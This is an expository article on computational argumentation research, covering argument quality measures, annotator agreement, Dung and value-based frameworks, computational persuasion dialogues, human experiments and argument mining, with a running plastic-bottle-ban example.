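# Computational argumentation research and what it teaches about persuasive AI

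## What the field studies, and the different senses of a good argument

Computational argumentation is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies arguments. An argument, in this sense, is one or more statements, the premises, that someone offers as reasons for another statement, the conclusion. Researchers represent arguments in forms a computer can reason with, find them in ordinary text, rate their quality and generate new ones. The work has produced search engines for arguments, software that scores the reasoning in student essays, and an IBM system that debated people in public. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can now attempt all of these tasks.

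Anyone who wants a computer to rate arguments has to decide what a high rating means. It might mean that the argument deserves to be believed, or that people who hear it will come to believe it. An argument can have one of these qualities without the other. The difference matters more than it used to, because language models now change people's minds in conversation, and some proposals for training and supervising AI systems rely on a judge who finds one side's case convincing. If "good" in the field's data has mostly meant "persuasive", then training a system on that data to argue well means training it to persuade people.

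### The tasks and who works on them

Computational argumentation differs from neighbouring work on language in its focus on reasons. Opinion mining, for instance, identifies what somebody thinks of a policy or product, whereas computational argumentation studies why they think it, as Lauscher, Wachsmuth and colleagues explain in *Scientia Potentia Est* (2021), a survey of the field.

Researchers often represent arguments as a graph, in which each argument is a point and an arrow from one point to another marks an attack, meaning that the first argument counts against the second. Argument mining uses a program to find premises and conclusions in ordinary text, along with the links between them. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) gathers 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets to test language models, and these tasks give a fair idea of the field's daily work. In one mining task,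 the model marks which stretches of a document belong to an argument. In another, it determines whether one passage supports or attacks another. In rating tasks, the model rates a single argument as low, medium or high, or picks the better of two. In generation tasks, it writes a counterargument to a given argument.

Researchers in computational argumentation come from three fields. One group works on logic in AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) traces their interest to research on defeasible reasoning, in which a reasoner withdraws a conclusion when new information arrives. For example, someone told that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Argumentation theorists are a looser group of philosophers, linguists and communication scholars. Many of them took up everyday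 argument because twentieth-century formal logic, designed for mathematics, fitted it badly. Researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language, arrived in numbers later. Henning Wachsmuth, one of the most active of them, wrote in a contribution to the seminar report *Conversational Search* (2020) that the computational analysis and synthesis of arguments had been on the rise for about five years.

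These communities mean different things by evaluating an argument. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), which takes the logical approach, lists three core tasks: extracting argument structures from text, generating arguments within formal constraints, and evaluating arguments by formal rules. In that kind of evaluation, a program works out which arguments survive the attacks on them. The result follows from the graph and the rules, so it doesn't require anyone's opinion of the argument. In language processing, the right answer to "how good is this argument?" is usually a label that people supplied, so it depends on which people the researchers asked and exactly what they asked them.

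### One argument, taken apart

A text from an online debate site, which Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, reprint as an example, calls for a ban on plastic water bottles. Tidied up, the core of it looks like this:

- Premise: Plastic water bottles pollute the land.
- Premise: The water in them is only filtered tap water.
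- Unstated assumption: The law should ban a polluting product when people have a good substitute at hand.
- Conclusion: Plastic water bottles should be illegal.

The writer never states the assumption, but without it the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone could accept both premises and still prefer a deposit scheme to a ban. Filling the gap takes judgment, because more than one assumption would connect the premises to the conclusion. "The law should ban everything that pollutes" would do so, but it would also ban cars, so an opponent could easily attack it. The usual advice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* calls the principle of charity, is to choose the reading that makes the argument as credible as possible. Often that means the weakest assumption that still supports the conclusion. The original text supports the weaker reading, since its author allows bottled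 water in emergencies such as Hurricane Katrina, when people had no tap water.

All of this is hard for a program. Words like "so" and "because" help it locate premises and conclusions, but "because" can also introduce a causal explanation, and people often leave such words out when the context makes their point clear. The program also has to infer the assumption, since the text doesn't state it.

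### Three views of quality

Is it a good argument? Scholars since antiquity have approached the matter from three directions.

On the logical view, an argument is an attempt to justify a conclusion, and a good one is cogent, meaning that its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient for it. A premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief. Theorists adopted this standard because it is often unclear whether a premise is true. The bottle argument is probably weakest on sufficiency, since pollution alone doesn't show that a ban is better than the alternatives.

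On the rhetorical view, an argument is an attempt to persuade, and its quality is its effectiveness, meaning how well it persuades the speaker's intended audience. The speaker's credibility counts, as do emotion and style. The same text can therefore be good for one audience and poor for another.

The dialectical view treats an argument as a move in an exchange between people who disagree. A good argument in this sense is reasonable, meaning that it helps settle the issue in a way the audience can accept and answers likely objections. The bottle text deserves some credit here for its remark about emergencies, but it omits harm to the economy and compostable bottles, both raised in a text on the other side.

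Wachsmuth and colleagues later divided these three into a longer list of dimensions for raters to score. How to distinguish the three is disputed, however. *Rhetoric, Dialectic, and Logic as Related to Argument* (2012) proposes that rhetoric is the theory of arguments in speeches, dialectic the theory of arguments in conversations, and logic the theory of good reasoning in both. If that is right, speeches have to meet the standards of logic as well as those of rhetoric. The paper rejects the common idea that the three are perspectives on an argument's process, procedure and product.

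In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), the philosopher Chaïm Perelman and his co-author Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca asked whether a strong argument is one that wins the adherence of its audience or one that ought to win it. Their own theory made argumentation relative to the audience, which seems to favour the first answer, but it also left room for the second. They distinguished particular audiences from a "universal audience" of all reasonable beings, and kept the word "convincing" for arguments that aim at the universal one. This distinction doesn't help much with measurement, because researchers can't recruit the universal audience for a study.

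The ambiguity carried over into computing. Wachsmuth and colleagues note that one team scored the "argument strength" of student essays by how many readers each essay would persuade, while the philosopher J. Anthony Blair roughly equates strength with cogency.

### Ratings, votes and changes of mind

Researchers have mostly collected three kinds of evidence about quality.

The most direct measure is an expert rating, in which trained raters score a text against a definition. For Wachsmuth and colleagues, three experts scored debate-site texts from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each dimension. Raters judge cogency from the argument itself, but to rate effectiveness they have to predict how other people will respond, and they may be wrong.

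A convincingness vote is a reader's choice of the more convincing of two arguments. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, collected such votes on 16,927 pairs, with five online workers judging each pair. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of the same question, so that workers would be less inclined to vote for the side they agreed with. Workers could also call a tie, and had to give a reason in writing. The instructions told them to be objective and not to judge the truth of the proposition. The votes therefore record which argument looked more convincing to a reader trying to be objective, not whether it changed anyone's mind, and 20% of the workers said they already held the view in question.

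Expert ratings and crowd votes overlap a good deal. *Argumentation Quality Assessment* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on 736 pairs of arguments, checking whether the winner of the vote also had the higher expert score. The measure was Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two orderings match completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. It was 0.64 for overall quality. The more telling result for Perelman's question is that votes correlated equally with cogency and effectiveness, at 0.59 each, so they can't be used to distinguish the two. Cogent arguments may really be the ones that persuade, or experts and crowd workers may both form one general impression of a text and report it under whatever name the researcher supplies. We can't determine which explanation is right from ratings or votes, because neither records whether anyone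 was persuaded.

That requires measured persuasion, which is the change in people's stated views or behaviour after they meet a message, compared with a control group that didn't meet it. The control group is needed because people's answers can shift even without the message. If support for a ban rises from 5.0 to 5.6 on a ten-point scale among people who read an argument, and from 5.0 to 5.2 among people who read something irrelevant, the argument's estimated effect is 0.4 points, not 0.6. *Is Two Better than One?* (2019), a study of computer characters that discuss films, measured perceived persuasion and belief change separately. Participants filled in a questionnaire on how persuaded they felt, and also rated their beliefs from −4 to 4 before and after the conversation. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) treats perceived persuasiveness as only a proxy, because people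 can find a message very persuasive in principle and still keep their own view.

Different measures can favour different arguments, as an invented example shows. Before a town votes on a bottle ban, two campaigners each write a text supporting it. One sets out what the council spends on clearing up bottles, gives test results for the tap water and explains what would happen in an emergency. The other falsely claims that bottled water sold in the town has failed a safety test. Experts who check the claims give the careful text 3 for cogency and the false one 1. When 100 readers see both texts and pick the more convincing, 65 choose the careful one, which includes figures and sounds fair. Researchers then give other residents one text each and measure their support for the ban before and after reading, on a scale from 0 to 10. Support rises by 0.1 among those who read the careful text and by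 0.9 among those who read the false one, and it doesn't change in a control group. Residents had heard about litter for years, but the safety claim was new to them and they had no way to check it.

How often real arguments behave like this is largely an empirical question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of the persuasive power of good arguments in general. It cites some experiments in which good arguments do sway people. It also cites research suggesting that beliefs tied to a person's political or religious identity hardly respond to argument, although that research has critics.

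### How far raters agree

A rating is a poor measurement if it depends entirely on who gives it, so researchers report annotator agreement, which is how often independent raters give the same label, corrected for luck. For example, two raters who each label the same 100 arguments strong or weak would probably agree on some of them by luck alone.

| | Second rater: strong | Second rater: weak |
|---|---|---|
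| First rater: strong | 45 | 5 |
| First rater: weak | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 arguments, or 80%. But some of that would happen if they labelled at random. The first rater says "strong" half the time and the second 60% of the time, so by chance both would say "strong" on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the arguments and both would say "weak" on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Chance alone gives 50%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

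κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance can lower the score a lot. Suppose each rater calls 90 of the 100 arguments strong, and they agree on 80 strong arguments but on no weak ones. Raw agreement is again 80%, but chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

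Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, it also comes to 0.60. Its advantage is that it can handle more than two raters, missing answers, and ordered scales, where 1 versus 3 is a worse disagreement than 1 versus 2.

The three experts disagreed about the effectiveness of the original bottle text, scoring it 3, 1 and 2. Across the whole collection, at least two of the three gave the same score for overall quality 94.4% of the time, but three people choosing among three scores at random would do so 78% of the time. Alpha for overall quality was 0.51 between the two experts who agreed most. Habernal and Gurevych reported neither kappa nor alpha for their votes because other researchers had disputed whether such measures suit crowdsourced data. In their pilot study,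 they compared individual workers' votes with the labels they had estimated from everyone's votes. The best-ranked worker on each pair matched those labels 93.5% of the time.

Even a high alpha would leave Perelman's question open, because raters can agree when they have all noticed the same merit or when the same irrelevant feature, possibly length, has impressed them all. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of 83 papers, calls length a questionable predictor of quality scores and notes that the makers of at least one dataset took steps to control for it.

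## Formal models of argument, from Toulmin to audience values (1958 to the 2000s)

The bottle text leaves out the assumption that connects its premises to its conclusion. The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such an assumption a warrant, and in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) he built a six-part model of argument around it. The claim is the conclusion, and the data are the facts the speaker offers for it. The warrant justifies the step from data to claim, and the backing is whatever supports the warrant, such as a statute or a body of research. A qualifier, such as "presumably", shows how firmly the speaker makes the claim. A rebuttal states when the warrant wouldn't apply.

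In Toulmin's own example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda generally are, and nationality law backs it. The rebuttal is that both of Harry's parents might have been foreigners. To make this a valid proof, a logician would have to add a premise ruling out every exception, and nobody arguing this way in ordinary life could list them all. In Toulmin's model it is a good argument as it stands, even though the speaker may later have to withdraw the conclusion.

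The model has a place for exceptions but no method for deciding what to believe when one person claims an exception holds and another denies it. This became a problem for philosophers and computer scientists over the next four decades.

### Defeaters and critical questions

The American philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater breaks the connection between the reason and the conclusion, without supporting the opposite. In Pollock's standard example, someone sees an object that looks red and concludes that it is red. If they then learn that a red light is shining on it, its appearance is no longer evidence of its colour, because a white object would look red too. But the object may still be red, so the light undercuts the conclusion without rebutting it.

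Opponents of a bottle ban can use either kind of defeater. "Bottle sales support the economy, so bottles should stay legal" is a rebutting defeater. "A deposit scheme would get rid of the litter" is an undercutting one, since litter is then no reason for a ban, though a ban might still be a good idea on other grounds. A supporter of the ban has to answer them differently. She can answer the point about sales by arguing that the environment matters more. That doesn't answer the point about deposits, so there she has to show that the scheme wouldn't work or find another reason for the ban.

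The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton approached the same problem through patterns of everyday reasoning, which he called argument schemes. Each scheme comes with critical questions that a listener can put to any argument of that pattern. The scheme from expert opinion goes roughly like this:

- Premise: E is an expert in a subject.
- Premise: E asserts that A is true, and A belongs to that subject.
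- Conclusion: A is plausibly true.

Walton listed six questions for evaluating an argument that claim A is true because expert E asserts it. How credible is E as an expert? Is E an expert in A's field? What exactly did E assert? Is E personally trustworthy? Do other experts agree? Is E's assertion based on evidence?

Suppose a campaigner says that a water chemist has declared the town's tap water safe. If the chemist works for the water company, the question about trust produces an undercutting defeater. If a second chemist has found lead in the water, the question about other experts produces a rebutting one. Until someone raises such a problem, the listener may provisionally accept the conclusion. Theorists have disagreed about whether asking a question is enough to suspend the argument. Asking what the chemist actually said is plausibly enough, but an accusation of bias usually needs some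 evidence.

An appeal to an expert can persuade someone who asks none of Walton's six questions. The questions test whether the listener ought to be persuaded, so they belong on the "ought to win" side of Perelman's distinction.

### Dung's argumentation frameworks

Toulmin, Pollock and Walton all studied the internal structure of arguments. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung ignored that structure in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). His theory treats an argument as an abstract entity, defined only by which arguments it attacks and which attack it. Dung wanted to give the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" a precise form.

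Dung illustrated his theory with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. One says that their governments can't negotiate because the other's government doesn't recognise his. The other replies that the non-recognition is mutual, so neither can yet claim victory. The first then calls the other's government terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, he has had the last word, and both of his arguments are acceptable under the theory, whether or not the accusation is true.

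Formally, an argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs of them. The pair (A, B) means that A attacks B. For any set S of arguments in the framework, Dung gives these definitions:

- S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- An argument A is acceptable with respect to S if, for every argument B that attacks A, some argument in S attacks B. In other words, S defends A.
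- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and every argument in S is acceptable with respect to S.
- S is a preferred extension if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.
- S is a stable extension if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it.
- The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S.

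The last definition is easier to follow as a procedure. In a finite framework, the procedure starts by applying F to the empty set, which gives exactly the arguments that nothing attacks. Each later round adds the arguments that the current set defends, and the procedure stops when a round adds nothing new.

A rule for choosing sets of arguments to accept is called a semantics. Grounded semantics suits a cautious reasoner, who accepts only what the procedure forces on them. A preferred extension is bolder, since it includes as much as it can while still defending itself. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, though either may be empty. Every stable extension is also preferred, but some frameworks have no stable extension. For instance, if each of three arguments attacks the next in a ring, no conflict-free set attacks everything outside it.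 Dung compared this to a love triangle in which each of three people prefers the next, so no marriage among them is stable. He didn't consider such frameworks mistaken, since these situations occur in the world.

Dung also showed that several existing systems of defeasible reasoning, including one of Pollock's, were special cases of his theory. That gave researchers one set of definitions for systems that had looked different.

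### The bottle ban as a graph

Here is the dispute about bottles as four arguments:

- A: The law should ban plastic water bottles, because they pollute.
- B: People need bottled water in emergencies, so the law shouldn't ban it.
- C: The law can exempt emergencies.
- D: Bottle sales support the economy, so the law should leave them alone.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and A and D attack each other. The procedure for finding the grounded extension starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, and here C is the only one. A has two attackers, B and D, and C attacks only B, so A isn't acceptable with respect to {C}. D isn't either, because C doesn't attack A. The procedure therefore stops at {C}.

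The set {A, C} is admissible because C attacks B, and A attacks D in return. {C, D} is also admissible because D attacks A in return. Adding any other argument to either set would create a conflict, so these are the two preferred extensions, and both are also stable. {B, D} is conflict-free but not admissible, since nothing in it attacks C. A cautious reasoner thus concludes only that the law can exempt emergencies, while a bolder one may either support or oppose the ban.

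Now suppose nobody mentions the exemption.

| | With C | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded extension | {C} | {B, D} |
| Preferred extensions | {A, C} and {C, D} | {B, D} |
| Stable extensions | {A, C} and {C, D} | {B, D} |

Without C, nothing attacks B, so B changes from out to in. B defeats A, which leaves D without an attacker, and the ban loses even though a reasonable person could have defended it. Nobody lied or reasoned incorrectly, and the calculation is correct for the arguments it was given. Someone who wants to defeat the ban need only hope that C doesn't come up. When debate is used for oversight, it relies on an opponent to supply such missing arguments.

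### Audiences and their values

The graph gives no basis for choosing between A and D. As the chapter *Value-based Argumentation* explains, when two arguments attack each other, grounded semantics accepts neither, while preferred semantics permits either one but offers no reason to choose it. People in real disputes often have a reason, because they care about some things more than others.

Trevor Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), inspired by Perelman's work on audiences, built such reasons into Dung's theory. In his example, one side wants to raise taxes to promote equality and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides may agree on what each policy would achieve and regard both equality and enterprise as good, but they disagree about which matters more.

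A value-based framework therefore adds a set of values to the graph and assigns each argument the one value that accepting it would promote. An audience is a ranking of those values. For a given audience, an argument defeats one it attacks unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher. In that case the attack fails, and the audience can accept both arguments. Dung's definitions then apply to the graph with the failed attacks removed.

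In the bottle dispute, let A promote the environment and D the economy, and let B and C both promote public safety. C defeats B for every audience, because an attack between arguments with the same value always succeeds. If the audience ranks the environment above the economy, D's attack on A fails and A's attack on D succeeds, so the audience accepts A and C. If it ranks the economy higher, the opposite happens and it accepts C and D. If it has no preference between the two, the original tie remains.

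Every audience accepts C, however it ranks the values. Bench-Capon calls such arguments objectively acceptable. He calls arguments that only some audiences accept, like A and D, subjectively acceptable. B is indefensible, since no audience accepts it. Objectively acceptable arguments mattered to him because people can agree on them without first agreeing about their values.

Values also change the effect of leaving C out. An audience that puts the environment first can now accept both A and B, agreeing that people need bottled water in emergencies but still wanting the ban. Without C, the ban loses the support of only those audiences that rank the environment above the economy but not above safety. Audiences that put the economy above the environment already opposed it.

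Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank first, so that nobody can dismiss a fact by ranking it low. If two factual arguments contradict each other, the person to be persuaded may believe whichever suits them, so a persuader has to win on either version of the facts. But the framework has no way to check whether a claim entered as a fact is true. If someone entered the false claim about the safety test in the earlier example as a fact and nobody disputed it, it would defeat any value-based argument it attacked, for every audience.

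### From a shared graph to a particular listener

Dung defined how to evaluate a finished set of arguments, but speakers in a conversation make their arguments one at a time and choose what to say next. Walton and the logician Erik Krabbe distinguished several types of dialogue by their starting point and goal. A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinion, and each party tries to get the other to accept their view. A negotiation starts from a conflict of interests and may end in a deal that changes nobody's opinion.

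Researchers modeled persuasion dialogues as games. The rules specify who may speak next, when the game ends, and which moves a speaker may make, such as claiming something, asking why, giving a reason, conceding or retracting. Each speaker has a commitment store, a public list of the statements that the speaker has claimed or conceded and not retracted. If a shopkeeper concedes that the tap water is safe, that statement goes on her list, and she must retract it before arguing that the town needs bottled water because the tap water is dangerous.

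A commitment is a public position, which may differ from what the person believes. The shopkeeper might concede the ban because she has run out of replies, yet still oppose it as strongly as before. Under the rules of the game, the other side has persuaded her, though a measurement of her opinion might show no change.

Anthony Hunter, a computer scientist at University College London, made the listener's beliefs part of the model. In what Hunter calls computational persuasion, a program has an argument graph, a model of one particular listener and a strategy for choosing its next move. The main intended use is behaviour change, such as persuading people to exercise more. The listener model gives each argument a probability that represents how strongly the listener believes it. The listener believes an argument if its probability is above 0.5 and disbelieves it if the probability is below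 0.5. Hunter and his colleagues also studied rules that a reasonable listener might follow, such as not believing both an argument and another argument that it attacks.

Suppose the program's goal is to get a listener to believe A, the argument for the ban. It can present C, about exempting emergencies, or a new argument that jobs in refilling would replace jobs in bottling. The first listener believes B at 0.8 and D at 0.2, so they worry mainly about emergencies. The program estimates that C has a 60% chance of raising their belief in A above 0.5 and that the jobs argument has a 25% chance, so it chooses C. The second listener believes B at 0.1 and D at 0.9. The program should give this listener the jobs argument, because C would answer an objection they don't have and might lead them to adopt it. In a longer dialogue, the program compares whole sequences of moves, including the listener's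 possible replies and its own possible answers. These figures are invented, but such systems do this kind of calculation.

*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021), by Emmanuel Hadoux, Hunter and Sylwia Polberg, reports a test of such a system on people. The system modelled its listeners' beliefs and concerns (the kinds of issue they cared about), and it outperformed a baseline that used neither to choose its moves.

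In this work, a good move is one likely to change the listener's mind. That is a legitimate aim when the goal is to help someone exercise, but the calculation would work just as well for a bad goal. Whether a move belongs to an admissible set affects the calculation only if the listener cares about that or the designer adds it as a constraint.

### What "defensible" depends on

Dung's theory defines exactly when a position can be defended against all the objections to it, but Perelman's "ought to win" has no comparably precise definition.

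The answer depends on the graph, however. If C were false because the country's constitution doesn't allow such exemptions, {C} would still be the grounded extension until someone added an argument saying so. Someone also has to decide which attacks to draw, and even experts vary. Bench-Capon's main example concerns Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin and takes some from another diabetic, Carla. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* points out that Bench-Capon drew the dispute as a chain of attacks in one paper and as a ring of three in another. In Dung's theory, a chain of three arguments has two acceptable ones, while a ring of three has none.

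Drawing the graph is therefore much of the work, and for decades people did it by hand. In some recent systems, a language model extracts the arguments and a formal solver evaluates them, so the solver's answer depends on what the model extracted.

### Do people judge arguments this way?

Dung described his subject as the mechanism humans use in argumentation, but he supported his theory with examples and proofs, not experiments. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) reports what seems to have been the first test of the theory on people. The researchers used the simplest case of defence, in which B attacks A and C attacks B. In one of their examples, A is that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. B is that the battery works because someone changed it today. C is that nobody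 changed it because the garage was closed today.

Twenty people in Dubai rated their confidence in A's conclusion on a scale from 1 to 7, across six sets of arguments like this one. Their average rating was 5.9 when they saw A alone, 4.0 when they also saw B, and 5.2 when they saw all three. C's defence of A therefore restored only part of the confidence lost after B was introduced, whereas Dung's definitions give A the same status when all three arguments are present as when A is alone.

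Rahwan and colleagues concluded that software that argues with people may do better to avoid a discussion that would reveal an objection, even when it has a good answer. In the bottle dispute, this means that a system arguing for the ban shouldn't bring up emergencies in order to explain the exemption. A person who wanted to know whether the ban was defensible would want to hear about both, so a system trying to inform rather than persuade should mention them.

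Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen found the same partial recovery in a similar experiment with a larger sample, reported in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*. Among the 103 people who gave complete answers, the average rating was 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 after the attack and defence. Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that hearing one objection might prompt people to think of others. If so, showing all three arguments at once might have prevented the drop, but a separate group who saw them that way gave an average of 5.12.

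Some researchers have concluded that arguments should have degrees of strength, which gradual semantics assign. One simple rule, from Philippe Besnard and Hunter, sets an argument's strength to 1 divided by the sum of 1 and its attackers' total strength. In the car battery example, C gets 1, B gets 1/2, and A gets 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.67. A's strength is 1 on its own, drops to 0.5 when B attacks it, and rises to about 0.67 when C attacks B, much as people's ratings fell and partly recovered.

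It would be a mistake to treat that match as proof that the rule is right.

In the bottle dispute, the same rule gives the ban a strength of about 0.46 and the economic argument 0.69. Without B and C, each would have 0.62. The ban loses strength because someone raised an objection to it, even though C answers that objection. People may react this way, but it is hard to see why they should. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues make a similar point about evidence in general, noting that people are poor at reasoning with probabilities, yet nobody concludes that probability theory is wrong. In their view, formal models of this kind are not meant to capture persuasiveness. Gradual methods also need a starting strength for each argument. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), which applies these methods to online discussions, describes the choice of starting strength as underexplored.

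The rival semantics give different answers in harder cases. Suppose John says that Alice is ill, and two people call him a liar, one saying that he makes up stories about his mother Alice and the other that he makes up stories about his daughter Alice. They contradict each other, but either way John is unreliable. Preferred semantics rejects his report, while grounded semantics leaves everything undecided. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, gave 130 students arguments with structures like these and asked them to accept each one, reject it or leave it undecided, first alone and then after a group discussion. Preferred semantics predicted 68.0% of the final answers and grounded semantics 49.2%, where guessing would get 33%. A less familiar rule called CF2, which doesn't require accepted arguments to be defended against every attack, did best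 at 72.4%, though its lead over preferred semantics comes from a single set of arguments.

In the earlier *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), Cramer and Guillaume had found grounded and CF2 semantics among the best predictors, so the ranking seems to depend on the task. People also see relations that a graph of attacks leaves out. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), Polberg and Hunter showed participants dialogues in five stages and found that they perceived support between statements that defence alone couldn't explain.

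*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports experiments that tested these frameworks with Argentine students, using a version of the insulin case. Argument A was that a diabetic may take the insulin because her life depends on it, and B was that this infringes the owner's property rights. C was that she may take it if she replaces it, and D was that she needn't replace it, since she could take it even if she were too poor to pay.

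Among 64 students in the first experiment, the value-based framework predicted 69.6% of judgments and Dung's framework 66.4%. A rule based only on each student's value preferences, and not on attacks between arguments, predicted 71.9%. In the second experiment, with 62 students, that rule's accuracy fell to 62.9%, while the value-based framework predicted 69.4% of judgments and Dung's 68.5%. These differences are too small to show which method predicts best.

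The answers on individual arguments are more informative. In Bench-Capon's graph, nothing attacks D, so every audience should accept it, but only 1% of the students accepted it in the first experiment and 4% in the second. When the researchers invited the second group to add arguments they thought were missing, 11 students wrote objections to D or reasons for replacing the insulin. One pointed out that Carla might also run out, which would endanger her life too.

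## Finding arguments in text with trained classifiers (2007 to 2021)

The formal models start from a graph that somebody has already drawn. By the mid-2000s, researchers in AI and law had several logics for reasoning about arguments, and a program called Araucaria let people drag pieces of a text into a diagram. But a person still had to read the text and decide where each piece belonged. A lawyer searching past judgments for an argument that might help a client needs far more text analyzed than anyone can diagram by hand.

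In *Automatic Detection of Arguments in Legal Texts* (2007), Moens, Boiy and colleagues tried to automate the first step in finding arguments, which is deciding whether a sentence contains one. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones, on 1,899 sentences that contained an argument and 1,899 that didn't. The sentences came from newspapers, court reports, parliamentary records, magazines and online discussions. The classifier judged each sentence separately, using simple features such as words, pairs of words, verbs and punctuation. The best combination of features was right 73.75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A ready-made list of 286 signal words and phrases, such as "but" and "consequently", got only 58%. Accuracy on legal judgments was about 68%, though there were only 138 such sentences.

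The researchers also examined 98 of the mistakes. About a fifth involved sentences that made sense only with the preceding text. Modal verbs and the word "but" accounted for another 28.5%. The word "more" led the classifier to label "You are treating me, father, more harshly than I deserve" as an argument. The researchers found no apparent cause for nearly a third of the mistakes.

Raquel Mochales Palau and Marie-Francine Moens then looked for structure within legal arguments. In 2009, they used a hand-written grammar to arrange the parts of an argument into a tree, but the grammar could detect a connection only if a word such as "therefore" marked it. By 2011, they had a classifier that separated conclusions from premises in legal decisions.

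### From a paragraph to a graph

Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, built what they believed was the first system to cover every step from raw text to a graph. Here is an invented paragraph to run through it:

> The town meeting was lively this week. The town should ban plastic water bottles, because they litter the river. Volunteers pulled out 4,000 of them last spring. Admittedly, people need bottled water in emergencies, but a ban can exempt those.

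The program begins by segmenting the text. It labels each word as the start of an argument component, the continuation of one, or neither. Here it should discard the sentence about the meeting and connecting words like "because", which leaves five components. Next it labels each component as a claim (this scheme's word for a conclusion) or a premise. Then it considers every ordered pair of components, 20 in this case, and decides which pairs are linked. Finally, it marks each link as support or attack. The correct output is:

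| Component | Type | Linked to | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town should ban plastic water bottles | Claim | – | – |
| They litter the river | Premise | The ban | Support |
| Volunteers pulled out 4,000 of them last spring | Premise | The litter | Support |
| People need bottled water in emergencies | Premise | The ban | Attack |
| A ban can exempt those | Premise | The emergencies | Attack |

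In a full essay, the program also looks for a "major claim", which is the writer's overall position. The claim of each paragraph supports or attacks the major claim.

Separate classifiers label the components and the links, so their answers can conflict. In the researchers' tests, for instance, the link classifier left 37.1% of premises unattached. An optimisation step therefore chooses the links with the highest total weight that form one or more trees. Each component may link to at most one other, loops are forbidden, and at least one component must link to nothing, which makes it a claim. The weight of a link from component i to component j is

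w(i, j) = ½ r(i, j) + ¼ (s(j) − s(i)) + ¼ c(j)

Here r(i, j) is 1 if the link classifier predicted that link and 0 otherwise, and c(j) is 1 if the other classifier labelled j a claim and 0 otherwise. The score s measures how much a component looks like a claim, judging by the predicted links in a paragraph of n components:

s(i) = (links into i − links out of i + n − 1) / (all predicted links + n − 1)

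Suppose the link classifier finds every link in the bottle paragraph except the one from the exemption to the emergencies. Then s is 6/7 for the ban, 3/7 for the emergencies and 4/7 for the exemption. Linking the exemption to the emergencies has a weight of ¼ × (3/7 − 4/7), or about −0.04. Linking it to the ban has a weight of ¼ × (6/7 − 4/7) + ¼, or about 0.32, so the program attaches the exemption to the ban. Nothing in the resulting graph attacks the objection about emergencies, so the ban loses under Dung's definitions, even though the writer answered the objection in the same sentence.

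Stab and Gurevych found that their system tended to flatten arguments in this way. It correctly identified only 34.7% of the 98 test arguments that contained a chain of reasoning. They attributed this to the weights, which favoured links to claims.

### What the essay scores measured

The essays came from an online forum where students ask for feedback on their writing. Three annotators followed 31 pages of guidelines to label the same 80 essays, and one of them labelled another 322 to train the program. Agreement on the 80 essays, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.88 for major claims, 0.83 for premises, 0.64 for claims, 0.71 for support links and 0.74 for attack links. When one annotator found a claim in a sentence, another found a premise there 31% of the time.

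Stab and Gurevych scored the program with F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of the true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They averaged F1 over the categories, so a rare category counted as much as a common one. This matters for attacks, which are rare. A program that labelled everything "support" would be right 92% of the time on the test essays, but its average F1 would be only 0.48.

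| Step | Simple rules | Program | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding components | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Labelling their type | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Linking them | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
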